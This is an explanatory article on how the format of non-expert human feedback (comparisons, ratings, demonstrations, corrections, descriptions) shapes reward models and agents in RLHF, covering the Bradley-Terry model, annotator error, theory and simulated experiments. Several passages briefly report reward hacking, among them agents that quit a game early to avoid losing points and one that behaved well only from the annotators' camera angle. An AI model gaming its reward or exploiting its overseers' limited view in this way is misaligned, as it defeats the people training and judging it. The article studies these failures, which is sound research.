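# How the format of non-expert human feedback affects what agents learn from it

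## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program on people's judgements of its behaviour. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulation. People watch short recordings of its behaviour and pick the better one, score them, or supply something better themselves. Training then shifts the agent toward what they approved. Researchers have applied the method to robots, games, image generators and, most prominently, chatbots. The judges are often paid online workers with no expertise in the task, which makes the format of their answers important, since some questions are easier to answer consistently than others and some answers carry more information.

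In Walker2d, a standard test task, an agent controls a simulated robot with a torso and two legs. The robot can move only left or right, and the aim is to walk to the right without falling. Many times a second, the agent receives the positions and speeds of the joints and chooses a turning force for each one. It chooses using a rule called a policy, which in practice is a neural network. After each step the environment returns a number, the reward. The sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour is the return (some researchers count later rewards less). In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Walker2d comes with a hand-written benchmark reward, which grows with forward speed and shrinks when the robot uses large forces.

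### Why ask people at all

A goal like walking to the right is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to express cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. The table and egg examples come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to modern neural networks. A rough formula tends to backfire because the agent maximizes what the formula measures rather than what its designer meant, which researchers call reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid losing points. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points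 out that a true reward may not exist where the standard is subjective taste. A household robot, for example, has to put things where its particular owners want them.

People can often recognize good behaviour that they can't specify or perform. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to judge, although the judges were the researchers themselves. But agents can also exploit the limits of human judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an agent that learned behaviour that looked right only from the annotators' camera angle.

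Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, too much for a person to enter a reward after every step. The usual solution is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from a modest number of human answers to predict how good a piece of behaviour is, and then supplies the reward at every step in the person's place. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent acts and improves its policy against the current reward model while people judge some of the resulting clips and the system refits the reward model to their answers. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

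Two works have set down encodings for most of the formats now in use: Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. For the walking robot they come to roughly this:

| Format | What the annotator gives | What the dataset holds | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "The left clip is better", or a tie | Both clips, with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) | Reward model |
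| Rating | 7 out of 10, or "good" | One clip, with a number or class | Reward model |
| Demonstration | A recording of the robot walking under the annotator's control | States and actions, step by step | Policy or reward model |
| Correction | A better version of a clip in which the robot stumbles | The original and the improved clip | Policy or reward model |
| Attribute comparison | Separate answers for speed, stride, torso height and so on | Both clips, with a list of answers | A model of attribute strength, then a reward model |
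| Boxes on an image | Rectangles around what matters | Corner coordinates of each box | An extra input to the policy |
| Key moments | The instants at which something decisive happens | A list of step numbers | An extra input to the policy |

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study saw two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. For the walking robot, their instructions were to watch the joint where the three limbs meet and pick the clip in which it moved further right, using its height to break ties. They could also click "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discarded the "can't tell" answers. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, so the 700 comparisons for a robot task took less than an hour.

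A comparison contains no number for the reward model to copy. What links the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the predicted return of clip A, that is, the reward model's outputs added up over every step of the clip. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

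Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the reward model predicts a return of 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)), which is about 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%.

Training compares that prediction with the annotator's answer using a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The loss here is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's answer. It is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the annotator picks A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the annotator picks B. A tie counts half toward each answer, so its loss is lowest when the two predicted returns are equal.

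The formula also determines the strength of the correction. When the annotator picks A, training widens the gap between the two returns with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model had given to B, and when the annotator picks B, training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. These corrections balance if 73 people in 100 choose A, so the model settles at a gap of 1 on a pair that many people have judged. Some disagreement is therefore useful, because how often people disagree shows how much better A is. Kaufmann and colleagues note that perfectly reliable annotators reveal only the order.

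The formula uses only the difference between returns, so predictions of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a standard mean and spread.

The formula also implies that errors become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but people who are tired or hit the wrong key make errors even when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, one wrong answer would produce a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the loss from a wrong answer at about 3. A common alternative is to multiply both returns by a rationality coefficient, β. The 73% in the example becomes 88% at β = 2, 62% at β = 0.5, and 50% at β = 0, where the annotator chooses at random.

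### Ratings and squared error

A rating concerns one clip, and the simplest way to learn from it is to treat the number as the clip's return. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues use scores from 1 to 10 and a squared-error loss, (rating − predicted return)². (For a handful of classes such as good, average and bad, Yuan and colleagues predict the class instead.)

Suppose an annotator scores the same two clips, with predicted returns of 3 and 2, as 8 and 7. The reward model has the right order and the right gap, but the squared error is 25 on each clip, and training will raise both predictions by five points. A comparison favouring the first clip would have produced a loss of 0.31 and left the average of the two predictions unchanged. The two formats also differ in how much a slip affects training. If someone types 1 instead of 9 for a clip the model already predicts at 9, the squared error is 64, and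 its gradient with respect to the predicted return grows in proportion to the error. In the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient from a single answer with respect to either predicted return never exceeds 1 in size.

Christiano and colleagues tested both kinds of target without human error by training the reward model on either exact returns or comparisons computed from them. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because returns there vary widely in size and are hard to fit. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better. So part of the advantage of comparisons in that work came from the fitting problem, not from people. The researchers also reported, however, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ratings have the advantages that a clip can be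 rated on its own and that a single number can convey how good it is, whereas a comparison conveys at most which of two clips is better.

### Demonstrations and corrections

To demonstrate, the annotator takes control of the robot and makes it walk. To correct, the annotator starts from a clip in which the robot stumbles and supplies a better version, either by specifying other actions or, with a physical robot, by pushing a limb to where it should have gone. According to *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), either kind of recording can be used to train the policy directly, through supervised learning that makes the agent reproduce the person's actions, or to train the reward model.

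The second route turns the recording into comparisons. A corrected clip counts as preferred to the original. A demonstration has no original, so Metz, Geiszl and colleagues pair it with clips of random behaviour and label the demonstration as better. In their experiments, this worked better than pairing it with other imperfect clips. The Bradley-Terry loss then applies unchanged.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon et al., 2020) generalises this idea by treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of possible behaviours, where the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(β × return). For a comparison, the set is two clips; for a correction, it is all the ways the person could have adjusted the original; for a demonstration, it is everything the robot could have done. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this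 formula and describes its limiting case, in which the demonstrator is perfectly rational and the demonstration beats every alternative.

This inference is a strong one to draw from a single recording, and it holds only if the demonstrator is skilled. A crowdworker who has never controlled six joints at once will produce a lurching walk, and the formula will treat the lurch as deliberate. Judging a clip does not require the skill to control the joints. Kaufmann and colleagues add that agents trained on demonstrations have difficulty outperforming the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

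### Attributes, boxes and key moments

A single overall preference doesn't show why the annotator chose one clip over another. In Yuan and colleagues' attribute format, the annotator sees two clips of the walking robot and answers five questions: which shows more speed, a longer stride, a stronger preference for the left leg, a higher torso, and a more human gait. These answers train a network, using a Bradley-Terry loss for each attribute, to rate the strength of each attribute in a clip from 0 to 1. Someone then sets target strengths. If the target is speed 1.0 and torso height 0.5, a clip at (0.9, 0.4) is 0.14 away and a clip at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 away, so the program labels the first as better. These labels train a reward model that takes the target as an input, so the same human answers can help train a fast walker or a tall one.

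Boxes and key moments don't indicate whether behaviour is good, so the reward has to come from another source, and Kaufmann and colleagues class marks of importance as a supplement to other feedback. In Yuan and colleagues' design, an object detector outlines everything in the picture, and the annotator only removes the boxes around irrelevant objects, such as the ladders in a climbing game. A network learns from the remaining boxes to produce a map of the important regions, and the policy receives that map alongside the image. For key moments, the annotator marks important steps, such as when an agent in a maze picks up a key or opens a door. A network learns to predict the nearest such state from the current one, and the policy receives the prediction as an intermediate goal.

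### Who the annotators are and how they go wrong

A crowdworker is someone whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform, usually without expertise in the task. Yuan and colleagues used a typical group of about 100 people aged 18 to 45, from many professions, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The obvious reasons to use crowdworkers are that they can supply many labels and do so at low cost. Yuan and colleagues wanted 2,000 comparisons for each of their robot tasks, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. A better reason is that a method that works only with specialists is of limited use if ordinary people are eventually to teach machines.

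According to *RLHF-Blender*, by Metz, Lindner and colleagues, the quality of annotators' answers depends on the format, the task, the stage of training, and the annotator's personality, knowledge and effort. The resulting errors are all called label noise, meaning labels that differ from those a chosen standard would give, but different kinds need different remedies.

Random errors are the mildest kind. They happen when the annotator looks away or two clips are nearly the same. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, so more labels help, and β or the 10% allowance can account for much of the remaining error.

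Differences in how people use a scale affect ratings more than other kinds of feedback. Suppose a generous annotator gives scores from 6 to 9, a harsh one gives scores from 2 to 5, and each sees different clips. The generous annotator may give a stumble a 6 while the harsh one gives a clean walk a 5, and a reward model that fits both scores will learn that stumbling is better. If both people had compared the two clips directly, they would have agreed that the clean walk was better. One person's use of the scale can also drift. After seeing only clips that end in a fall, an annotator may give a 7 to a clip they would otherwise have scored lower.

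The most serious error occurs when annotators have a different idea of the task from the one intended, because more labels from the same people only reinforce it, whatever the format. This can easily happen with a walking robot. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise movement to the right, while Yuan and colleagues told their crowdworkers that a robot about to fall is the worse choice even if it has travelled further. Careful annotators would therefore favour a clip of a robot lunging forward and starting to topple under the first instructions but not the second. Yuan and colleagues also included low energy use in the goal, but their rules for choosing mention only gait and distance, and annotators cannot see energy use in a video. Christiano and colleagues had removed the penalty on large forces from their robot tasks because annotators could not see those either.

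### Three measures of success

Label agreement is the share of labels that match a reference, which may be an expert, another annotator or a scripted annotator (a program that computes labels from the benchmark reward). The figure means little unless it is compared with the rate that guessing would give and the highest rate one could realistically expect. In one early project on language models that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, researchers and paid labellers made the same choice among four options only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would have given 25%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

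Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model predicts a higher return for the clip the annotator preferred. It measures agreement with the annotators, so if they all favour lunging, a model that has learned to reward lunging will score very well.

Agent performance is how well the trained agent does the task, measured by benchmark return, success rate or people's judgement of the final behaviour. It can be poor even when the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the game Pong entirely on clips from the start of training, with error-free computed labels. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The clips showed only beginner play, and the agent's behaviour soon differed from it as the agent improved.

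Labels that match the benchmark reward less closely can also train a better agent. On a four-legged robot task, contractors were told to prefer whichever robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only after that. Their labels cannot have matched the benchmark reward as closely as a scripted annotator's, which match it by construction. Yet the agent trained on the contractors' labels earned a clearly higher benchmark return than the one trained on scripted labels, though only in a single run, apparently because staying upright was useful to learn first.

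## What theory says about ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

Ratings seem to contain all the information that comparisons do, and more. If an annotator gives one clip an 8 and another a 6, the scores show that the first is better, but knowing only that the first is better isn't enough to recover the scores. A scale from 0 to 100 allows 101 answers, or at most 6.7 bits of information, while a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit. By this reasoning, a comparison discards most of the information in a pair of ratings, so there is never a reason to ask for a comparison.

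### The data processing argument

This reasoning rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A summary computed from clip ratings alone, such as their order, cannot contain more information about the clips' quality than the ratings do. No estimate of quality made from the summary can therefore be better than the best estimate made from the ratings.

The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons computed from ratings. A person who compares two clips makes a new judgement, which may be more accurate than the two scores they would have given. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, at 20 cents each, and admitted only people with at least 100 approved jobs and a 95% approval rate. They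 randomly assigned workers either to type a number for every item or to see the same items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number.

To put the two versions on an equal footing, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher number. A tie counted as half an error. The revised figures come from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

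| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
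| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, "errors" means how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparing was more accurate than rating in six of the seven tasks, but in four of those six the difference was four points or less. The 2014 version reported a 46% error rate for rated distances, which made the case for comparing look stronger.

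*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed six of the tasks. If people compare two items by silently scoring both and subtracting, the 2,017 direct comparisons should follow the same pattern as the 1,671 derived from ratings. The patterns differed (p = 0.003), although the test treats answers as independent and each worker gave several. So the data processing argument does not hold in general for human answers.

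The claim that comparing is faster also needs qualifying, because comparing required fewer answers. The six tasks had 74 items in total, and the response counts imply one comparison for every two items. A worker who compared ten photographs therefore gave five answers in 31 seconds, while a worker who rated them gave ten in 70 seconds. Per answer, comparing took about as long as rating, and somewhat longer for taglines and spelling.

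### How noisy ratings must be before comparisons win

Greater accuracy per answer doesn't settle which format to use, because an accurate comparison still conveys less than an accurate number. To weigh the two, Shah and colleagues assume that each of d items has a true quality between −B and B. A rating is the true quality plus random error with standard deviation r. A comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus random error with standard deviation c, and the annotator picks whichever item the sum favours. (This is the Thurstone model, which has the same structure as the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal curve.)

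They then ask for the minimax error, which is the average squared error per item under the best possible method of estimation and the least favourable set of qualities. With n answers spread evenly over the items or pairs, and n large enough, it is

ratings: r² × d/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × c² × d/n and (5/κ²) × c² × d/n

Here κ is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an annotator correctly orders the best possible and worst possible items. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so which format is better depends only on r, c and B, not on the number of items or answers. A designer can therefore choose between the formats by estimating the noise of each in a small pilot with known answers.

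But the constants in these bounds are too loose to settle which format to use. Suppose qualities run from −1 to 1 and comparison noise is 2. Annotators then order the best and worst items correctly 84% of the time, κ is 0.133, and the upper bound for comparisons is about 1,120 × d/n. Comparisons are certain to be more accurate once r² exceeds 1,120, which requires rating noise above 33 on a scale two units wide. Ratings are certain to be more accurate only when their noise is below 0.02. Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary open.

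A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful estimate of when comparisons beat ratings in this example. A comparison records only which item seemed better, which keeps 64% of the information in the noisy difference when the two items are equally good and 44% when they are two units apart. But each comparison gives information about two items, while each rating covers only one. Together, these effects mean that comparisons do better when the squared rating noise, r², exceeds c² / (2 × 0.64) for equally good items, or c² / (2 × 0.44) for items two units apart, where c is the comparison noise. With many items and comparison noise of 2, the crossover falls at rating noise between 1.8 and 2.1, so the better format is roughly the one with less noise per answer.

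The result of this calculation depends on how people make comparisons. If they scored both options and subtracted, the errors in both scores would enter the comparison, and rating noise of 1.4 would produce comparison noise of 2. Rating noise of 1.4 is below the crossover, so ratings would win, as the data processing argument predicts. For comparisons to win in this example, people must judge differences with a fifth to a third less noise than subtraction would give.

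Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time and estimated the true values from them. The squared error was about the same for spelling (0.358 from comparisons, 0.350 from ratings) and somewhat lower from comparisons for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in both tasks. The result for distances, where comparisons appeared to have by far their largest advantage, is doubtful. The pooled figures are identical in the 2014 and 2015 versions of the paper, even though the raw error for rated distances fell from 46% to 20%, and the pooled ratings put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order.

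The accuracy of estimates from comparisons also depends on which pairs people see. If workers compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, mistakes accumulate along the chain, and the total squared error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items. It grows with the square if the pairs are spread evenly over all the items.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the question from estimating quality to choosing actions. The agent sees a situation, takes one action and learns from a fixed set of human answers. Raters may distort the true reward in any way that preserves its order on average. In one example they square it, so rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.01 and 0.04 and are harder to tell apart. When such distortion was extreme, learning from comparisons had a better guarantee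 than learning from ratings. This provable advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed equally strong distortion and noise in the comparisons. The results therefore favor comparisons only if people make smaller errors when comparing than when rating.

### When people use the scale differently

The discussion so far assumes that every rater uses the same scale. When raters use different scales, a common response is to keep only each person's ranking, on the view that the scores themselves can't be trusted. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that this wastes information even if nothing is known about the scales except that each person gives better items higher scores.

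The generous annotator might give a clean walk 9 and a stumble 6, while the harsh one might give them 5 and 2. If each annotator rates one clip, assigned at random, the walk and the stumble score either 9 and 2 or 5 and 6. Choosing the clip with the higher score is then right only half the time, and Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule can guarantee better.

A randomised rule can do better than chance. It chooses the clip with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w rises with the gap between the scores, for example w = gap/(1 + gap). When the walk scores 7 points higher, the rule chooses it 94% of the time. When the stumble scores 1 point higher, the rule still chooses the walk 25% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right 59% of the time. It works because the better clip's lead under one assignment is always larger than its deficit under the other,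 however odd the two scales are.

The gain can be small. In a simulation by Wang and Shah with one biased reviewer, the best setting made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers used the same scale, that setting made only about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while trusting the higher score would have made none. More importantly, the proof compares scores with the rankings contained in those same scores, so it supports keeping ratings one already has. It doesn't show that asking for scores beats asking one person to compare both clips. Wang and Shah had peer review in mind and explicitly excluded quick crowdsourced jobs, where a worker's scores may contradict the order that worker would give.

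Their scales are also continuous, so the same person never gives two different clips the same score. With good-or-bad labels, nearly all pairs tie. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, analyze how such ties affect ranking. In their model, everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, but each person has a private threshold and calls an item good if its quality exceeds it. If quality and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only 2% of people give different labels to two clips with qualities 0.62 and 0.64, and nobody knows in advance who they are.

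Ranking n items almost perfectly therefore takes on the order of n² people, while sorting them by error-free comparisons takes on the order of n log n answers. Ignoring constant factors, 100 clips would take about 10,000 people or several hundred comparisons. A scale with k levels has k − 1 thresholds, which divides the number of people needed by k − 1, so scores from 0 to 10 would take about 1,000 people.

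Most of that effort goes into separating clips that are almost equally good, which a reward model may not need to do. Villemaud and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case total displacement of about 2n²/m places for n items and m thresholds. A crowd of 100 people, the size Yuan and colleagues used, would supply 1,000 thresholds on a 0-to-10 scale, enough to rank 100 clips with a total displacement of about 20 places, or a fifth of a place per clip. Even with good-or-bad labels, the average displacement would be between one and two places. The result is a strong argument against using coarse ratings for fine rankings, but a much weaker one against using them to train an agent.

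Rankings have a different limitation: they omit how much better one item is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only comparisons of responses can reliably identify the language model that people would most prefer. For example, one policy for the walking robot might look slightly smoother than another from nine starting positions but fall over from the tenth. It would win nine comparisons out of ten, and the answers would not show that the fall matters more than the smoothness.

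The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often people disagree, which works only if people disagree less when more is at stake. But people can also agree completely about a difference that is obvious but trivial. Whitfill and Slocum instead collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay to get one response rather than another. Adding these judgements to the training data improved language models' results on tests such as Arena-Hard.

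### How each format narrows down the reward

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares formats by how many possible rewards remain consistent with the feedback. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features whose weights the learner has to find.

Suppose the walking robot's reward is a × distance + b × steadiness. Every possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, and because doubling both weights changes no decision, only the direction from the centre matters. Three clips start from the same position:

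| Clip | Distance | Steadiness | Return if a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If the annotator prefers A to B, then 3a + b must be at least a + 2b, so b is at most 2a. This rules out every point on one side of the line b = 2a, which passes through the origin. Each comparison rules out half the plane in this way, and several together leave a wedge with its point at the origin.

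A demonstration implies several comparisons at once. Someone who demonstrates C implies that it beats both A and B, which leaves a wedge of 108 degrees, or 30% of the plane, while a single comparison leaves 50%. But further perfect demonstrations from the same position would only repeat C, so they would never reveal whether A is better than B. Comparing A and B directly can reveal this, which shrinks the wedge to 37 degrees, or 10% of the plane.

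This idea underlies the paper's first proposition, that a complete set of comparisons narrows down the reward more than a complete set of demonstrations. The proposition holds because everything a perfect demonstration implies is a comparison between the demonstration and an alternative. The same reasoning covers corrections, which compare two clips with the same starting position. In the example, corrections could narrow down the reward as much as comparisons. They narrow it down less only when some informative pair of clips starts from two different positions. A third proposition covers emergency stops, where a person halts the agent. Each stop compares a clip with a version of the same clip in which the agent stays put, so it gives information only about features that occur in that clip.

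The order is different with few answers. In a small grid-world simulation with two features, demonstrations left the smallest wedge of the plane at every budget from 1 to 20 answers. Comparisons came close only with about 15 or more answers, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more of the plane remaining.

How much an agent learns from comparisons also depends on which clips are paired. In a maze with lava, emergency stops led to better behaviour than randomly chosen comparisons, because people stop the agent just before it enters the lava, while two random clips rarely differ in lava contact. If a feature is the same in every clip from an environment, no feedback format can reveal that feature's weight there, however many answers people give.

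### Testing the assumptions

Comparisons have an advantage over corrections only when the clips being compared start from different positions. A program can compare such clips easily by adding up their features. A person who sees one robot walking on flat ground and another recovering from a push has to decide whether to judge the outcome or how well the robot coped. Two careful people may decide differently, and an answer of "can't tell" doesn't rule out any reward functions.

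The assumption of error-free answers is harder to defend. A wrong comparison removes the half of the plane that contains the true weights, and later correct answers can't bring it back. Even in the circle task, which had the lowest error rate of Shah and colleagues' seven tasks, 6% of comparisons were wrong. At that rate, 20 independent comparisons have a 71% chance of at least one mistake. Real systems avoid this problem by treating answers as probabilistic, as the Bradley-Terry model does, but then the wedges lose their sharp edges and the proofs no longer apply.

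Mistakes do more harm in demonstrations, because one clumsy recording places many false constraints on the reward at once. The paper assumes a teacher who knows the true reward, and leaves noisy human feedback to future work. Its propositions describe the most that each format could convey, and a crowdworker's feedback would fall some way short of that.

### Exploration and the annotator's time

Most of these results concern a fixed set of items or clips, but a learning agent keeps producing new behaviour, and its current policy determines which clips people see. Better estimates for old clips may not help with behaviour that nobody has judged, as with the Pong agent that learned from early clips and never learned to score.

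Some theory does include exploration. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner repeatedly picks two policies, runs each one and gets a comparison of the results. The paper treats this as a weaker form of learning from a numerical score for the whole run. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work that converts ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms into ones that learn from comparisons and carries over their guarantees. But these analyses assume a formula for how answers depend on reward, and they leave out the finding that people make different errors in different formats, which was the reason to doubt the data processing argument.

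The theorems are also stated in terms of the number of answers or people, not working time. In the grid-world simulation, a demonstration and a comparison each used one unit of the budget, and a single demonstration narrowed the weights about as much as 15 to 20 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, 15 to 20 comparisons would take about a minute. If recording one good demonstration takes longer than that, comparisons narrow down the reward more in the same working time.

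## Simulated annotators using different formats on the same tasks

Theorems about ideal learners leave out the neural network that learns the reward and the agent that then trains on it. Testing those parts takes thousands of answers in every format about the same tasks, which are hard to collect from people. A program can produce 10,000 answers in about an hour, because it can look up the benchmark reward and use an already trained agent to give demonstrations. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz and colleagues simulated six formats this way in ten environments: six simulated bodies learning to move (including Walker2d), three driving tasks, and a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole.

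### Six formats from one benchmark reward

In each environment, the researchers first trained agents on the benchmark reward and kept the best four as experts. They then sampled 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from 20 saved stages of the experts' training, so the clips range from clumsy to skilled. They built five such datasets per environment because a single sample might be unrepresentative.

| Format | What the program did | What the reward model learned |
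|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of returns into ten equal bands and scored each clip from 1 to 10 | To predict the score |
| Comparison | Chose the clip with the higher return and skipped near-ties | To prefer the chosen clip |
| Correction | Returned to the start of a clip, let the experts try, and kept the best attempt if it beat the original | To prefer the expert's attempt to the original |
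| Demonstration | Used the same expert attempts without the originals | To prefer the expert's attempt to random behaviour |
| Description | Sorted individual steps into 10,000 groups and gave each group its average true reward | To predict that average |
| Description comparison | Took two of these groups and chose the one with the higher average | To prefer the chosen group |

A description is a judgement about a type of moment. For the walking robot, one might give 3 points to every time step in which the robot is upright, moving fast and swinging its left leg forward. The program finds these types by clustering, which groups time steps with similar joint positions, speeds and forces.

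The researchers trained a separate reward model for each format, using squared error for numbers and the Bradley-Terry loss for choices. They then froze each reward model and trained a new agent on its output. In Christiano and colleagues' system, people kept judging new clips as the agent improved. Here, the reward model was trained on behaviour from every stage of learning, including expert play, before the new agent started training.

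### Results with error-free labels

In three environments, some formats produced agents that matched the experts. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than those trained on the benchmark reward. Descriptions and description comparisons were generally the strongest formats, but demonstrations were best in Swimmer. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and Metz and colleagues concluded that their results challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior.

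The main argument for comparisons is that people judge differences more consistently than they give scores. The experiment removes this supposed advantage, because the simulated annotator computes both comparisons and ratings from the same exact returns. It does show that comparisons aren't inherently easier for a reward model to learn from.

Descriptions succeed because each one gives a number for a single step, whereas a rating gives one number for up to 50 steps and the reward model has to infer which of them account for it. The 10,000 clips contain about 500,000 steps, so each description averages the true rewards of about 50 similar steps, and together the descriptions closely approximate the benchmark reward.

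When Metz and colleagues retrained the reward models on smaller samples of the data, every format did worse, but comparisons held up relatively well while ratings and descriptions declined noticeably. The researchers caution that they had set the rating bands and the groups of steps using the full dataset. With fewer descriptions, for example, a real project would use broader groups that still covered everything, whereas the experiment deleted some of the narrow ones.

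### Adding errors to the labels

To simulate mistakes, the researchers added random noise to the returns and recomputed the labels. This often flipped comparisons between nearly equal clips but seldom flipped those between very different ones. It also shifted ratings along the scale and gave descriptions the wrong averages. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions.

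The agents often performed surprisingly well, even when noise had made the reward model much less accurate. Descriptions were the most robust to noise, which had a large effect on them only in Swimmer, and noisy descriptions sometimes worked better than error-free ones. Ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the benchmark reward. Demonstrations changed less, but they had agreed with it less to begin with.

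Moderate noise also helped some agents trained on other formats, especially corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it works like label smoothing, which softens training labels to stop a network from becoming overconfident. Suppose an expert improves one clip's return from 100 to 101 and another's from 20 to 150. Without noise, both corrections get the same label, "better", and training pushes the reward model to widen the gap in both cases. With noise, small improvements like the first get the wrong label almost half the time while large ones keep theirs, so the labels reflect the size of the differences, as disagreement between people does. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately, and they ran only three agents at each noise level.

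Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this way of adding noise may underestimate misclicks and misunderstandings, which also affect comparisons between very different clips. The noise in demonstrations is even less realistic. The program altered the recording after the expert had finished walking, so a wrong force never made the robot stumble. When a novice applies the wrong force, the robot lurches, and the novice has to recover from a position the expert would never have reached.

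### Accurate reward models and weak agents

Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between how closely a reward model agreed with the benchmark reward on separate clips and how well the resulting agent performed. In Ant, the learned rewards agreed closely with the benchmark, but the agents performed poorly. In Humanoid, agreement was lower than in the other simulated bodies, yet agents came close to expert performance, particularly those trained on demonstrations.

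This is probably because agreement with held-out labels is averaged over existing clips, whereas an agent searches for whatever scores highest. A reward model that scores nearly all ordinary walking correctly can still overvalue one strange posture, which the agent may find. A model trained to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour may be poor at grading mediocre walks but still reward the agent for becoming more like the expert. Researchers who test formats only on held-out labels can therefore choose one that trains agents less well.

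### Averaging six reward models

Combining formats might help if they have different weaknesses. Metz and colleagues put the outputs of the six reward models on a common scale and averaged them. They also tried giving more weight to models whose internal sub-networks agreed with one another. In HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged running robot, the combined reward matched the best single format. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average single format and sometimes did worse.

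Earlier trials in HalfCheetah suggest that one cause is including a weak format. Corrections were the weakest format there. Every pair of formats without them trained better agents than either format alone, but adding corrections tended to make the results worse. Averaging reward models gives a poor one as much influence as a good one. Weighting them by confidence doesn't necessarily fix this, because a model can be confident and wrong.

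### Learning one reward from four formats

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals together. Their method treats every answer as evidence about the same hidden reward. For each format, a formula gives the probability of an answer if a particular reward were the true one. Multiplying these probabilities measures how well that reward fits all the answers, so nobody has to decide how much weight one demonstration should get relative to 25 comparisons.

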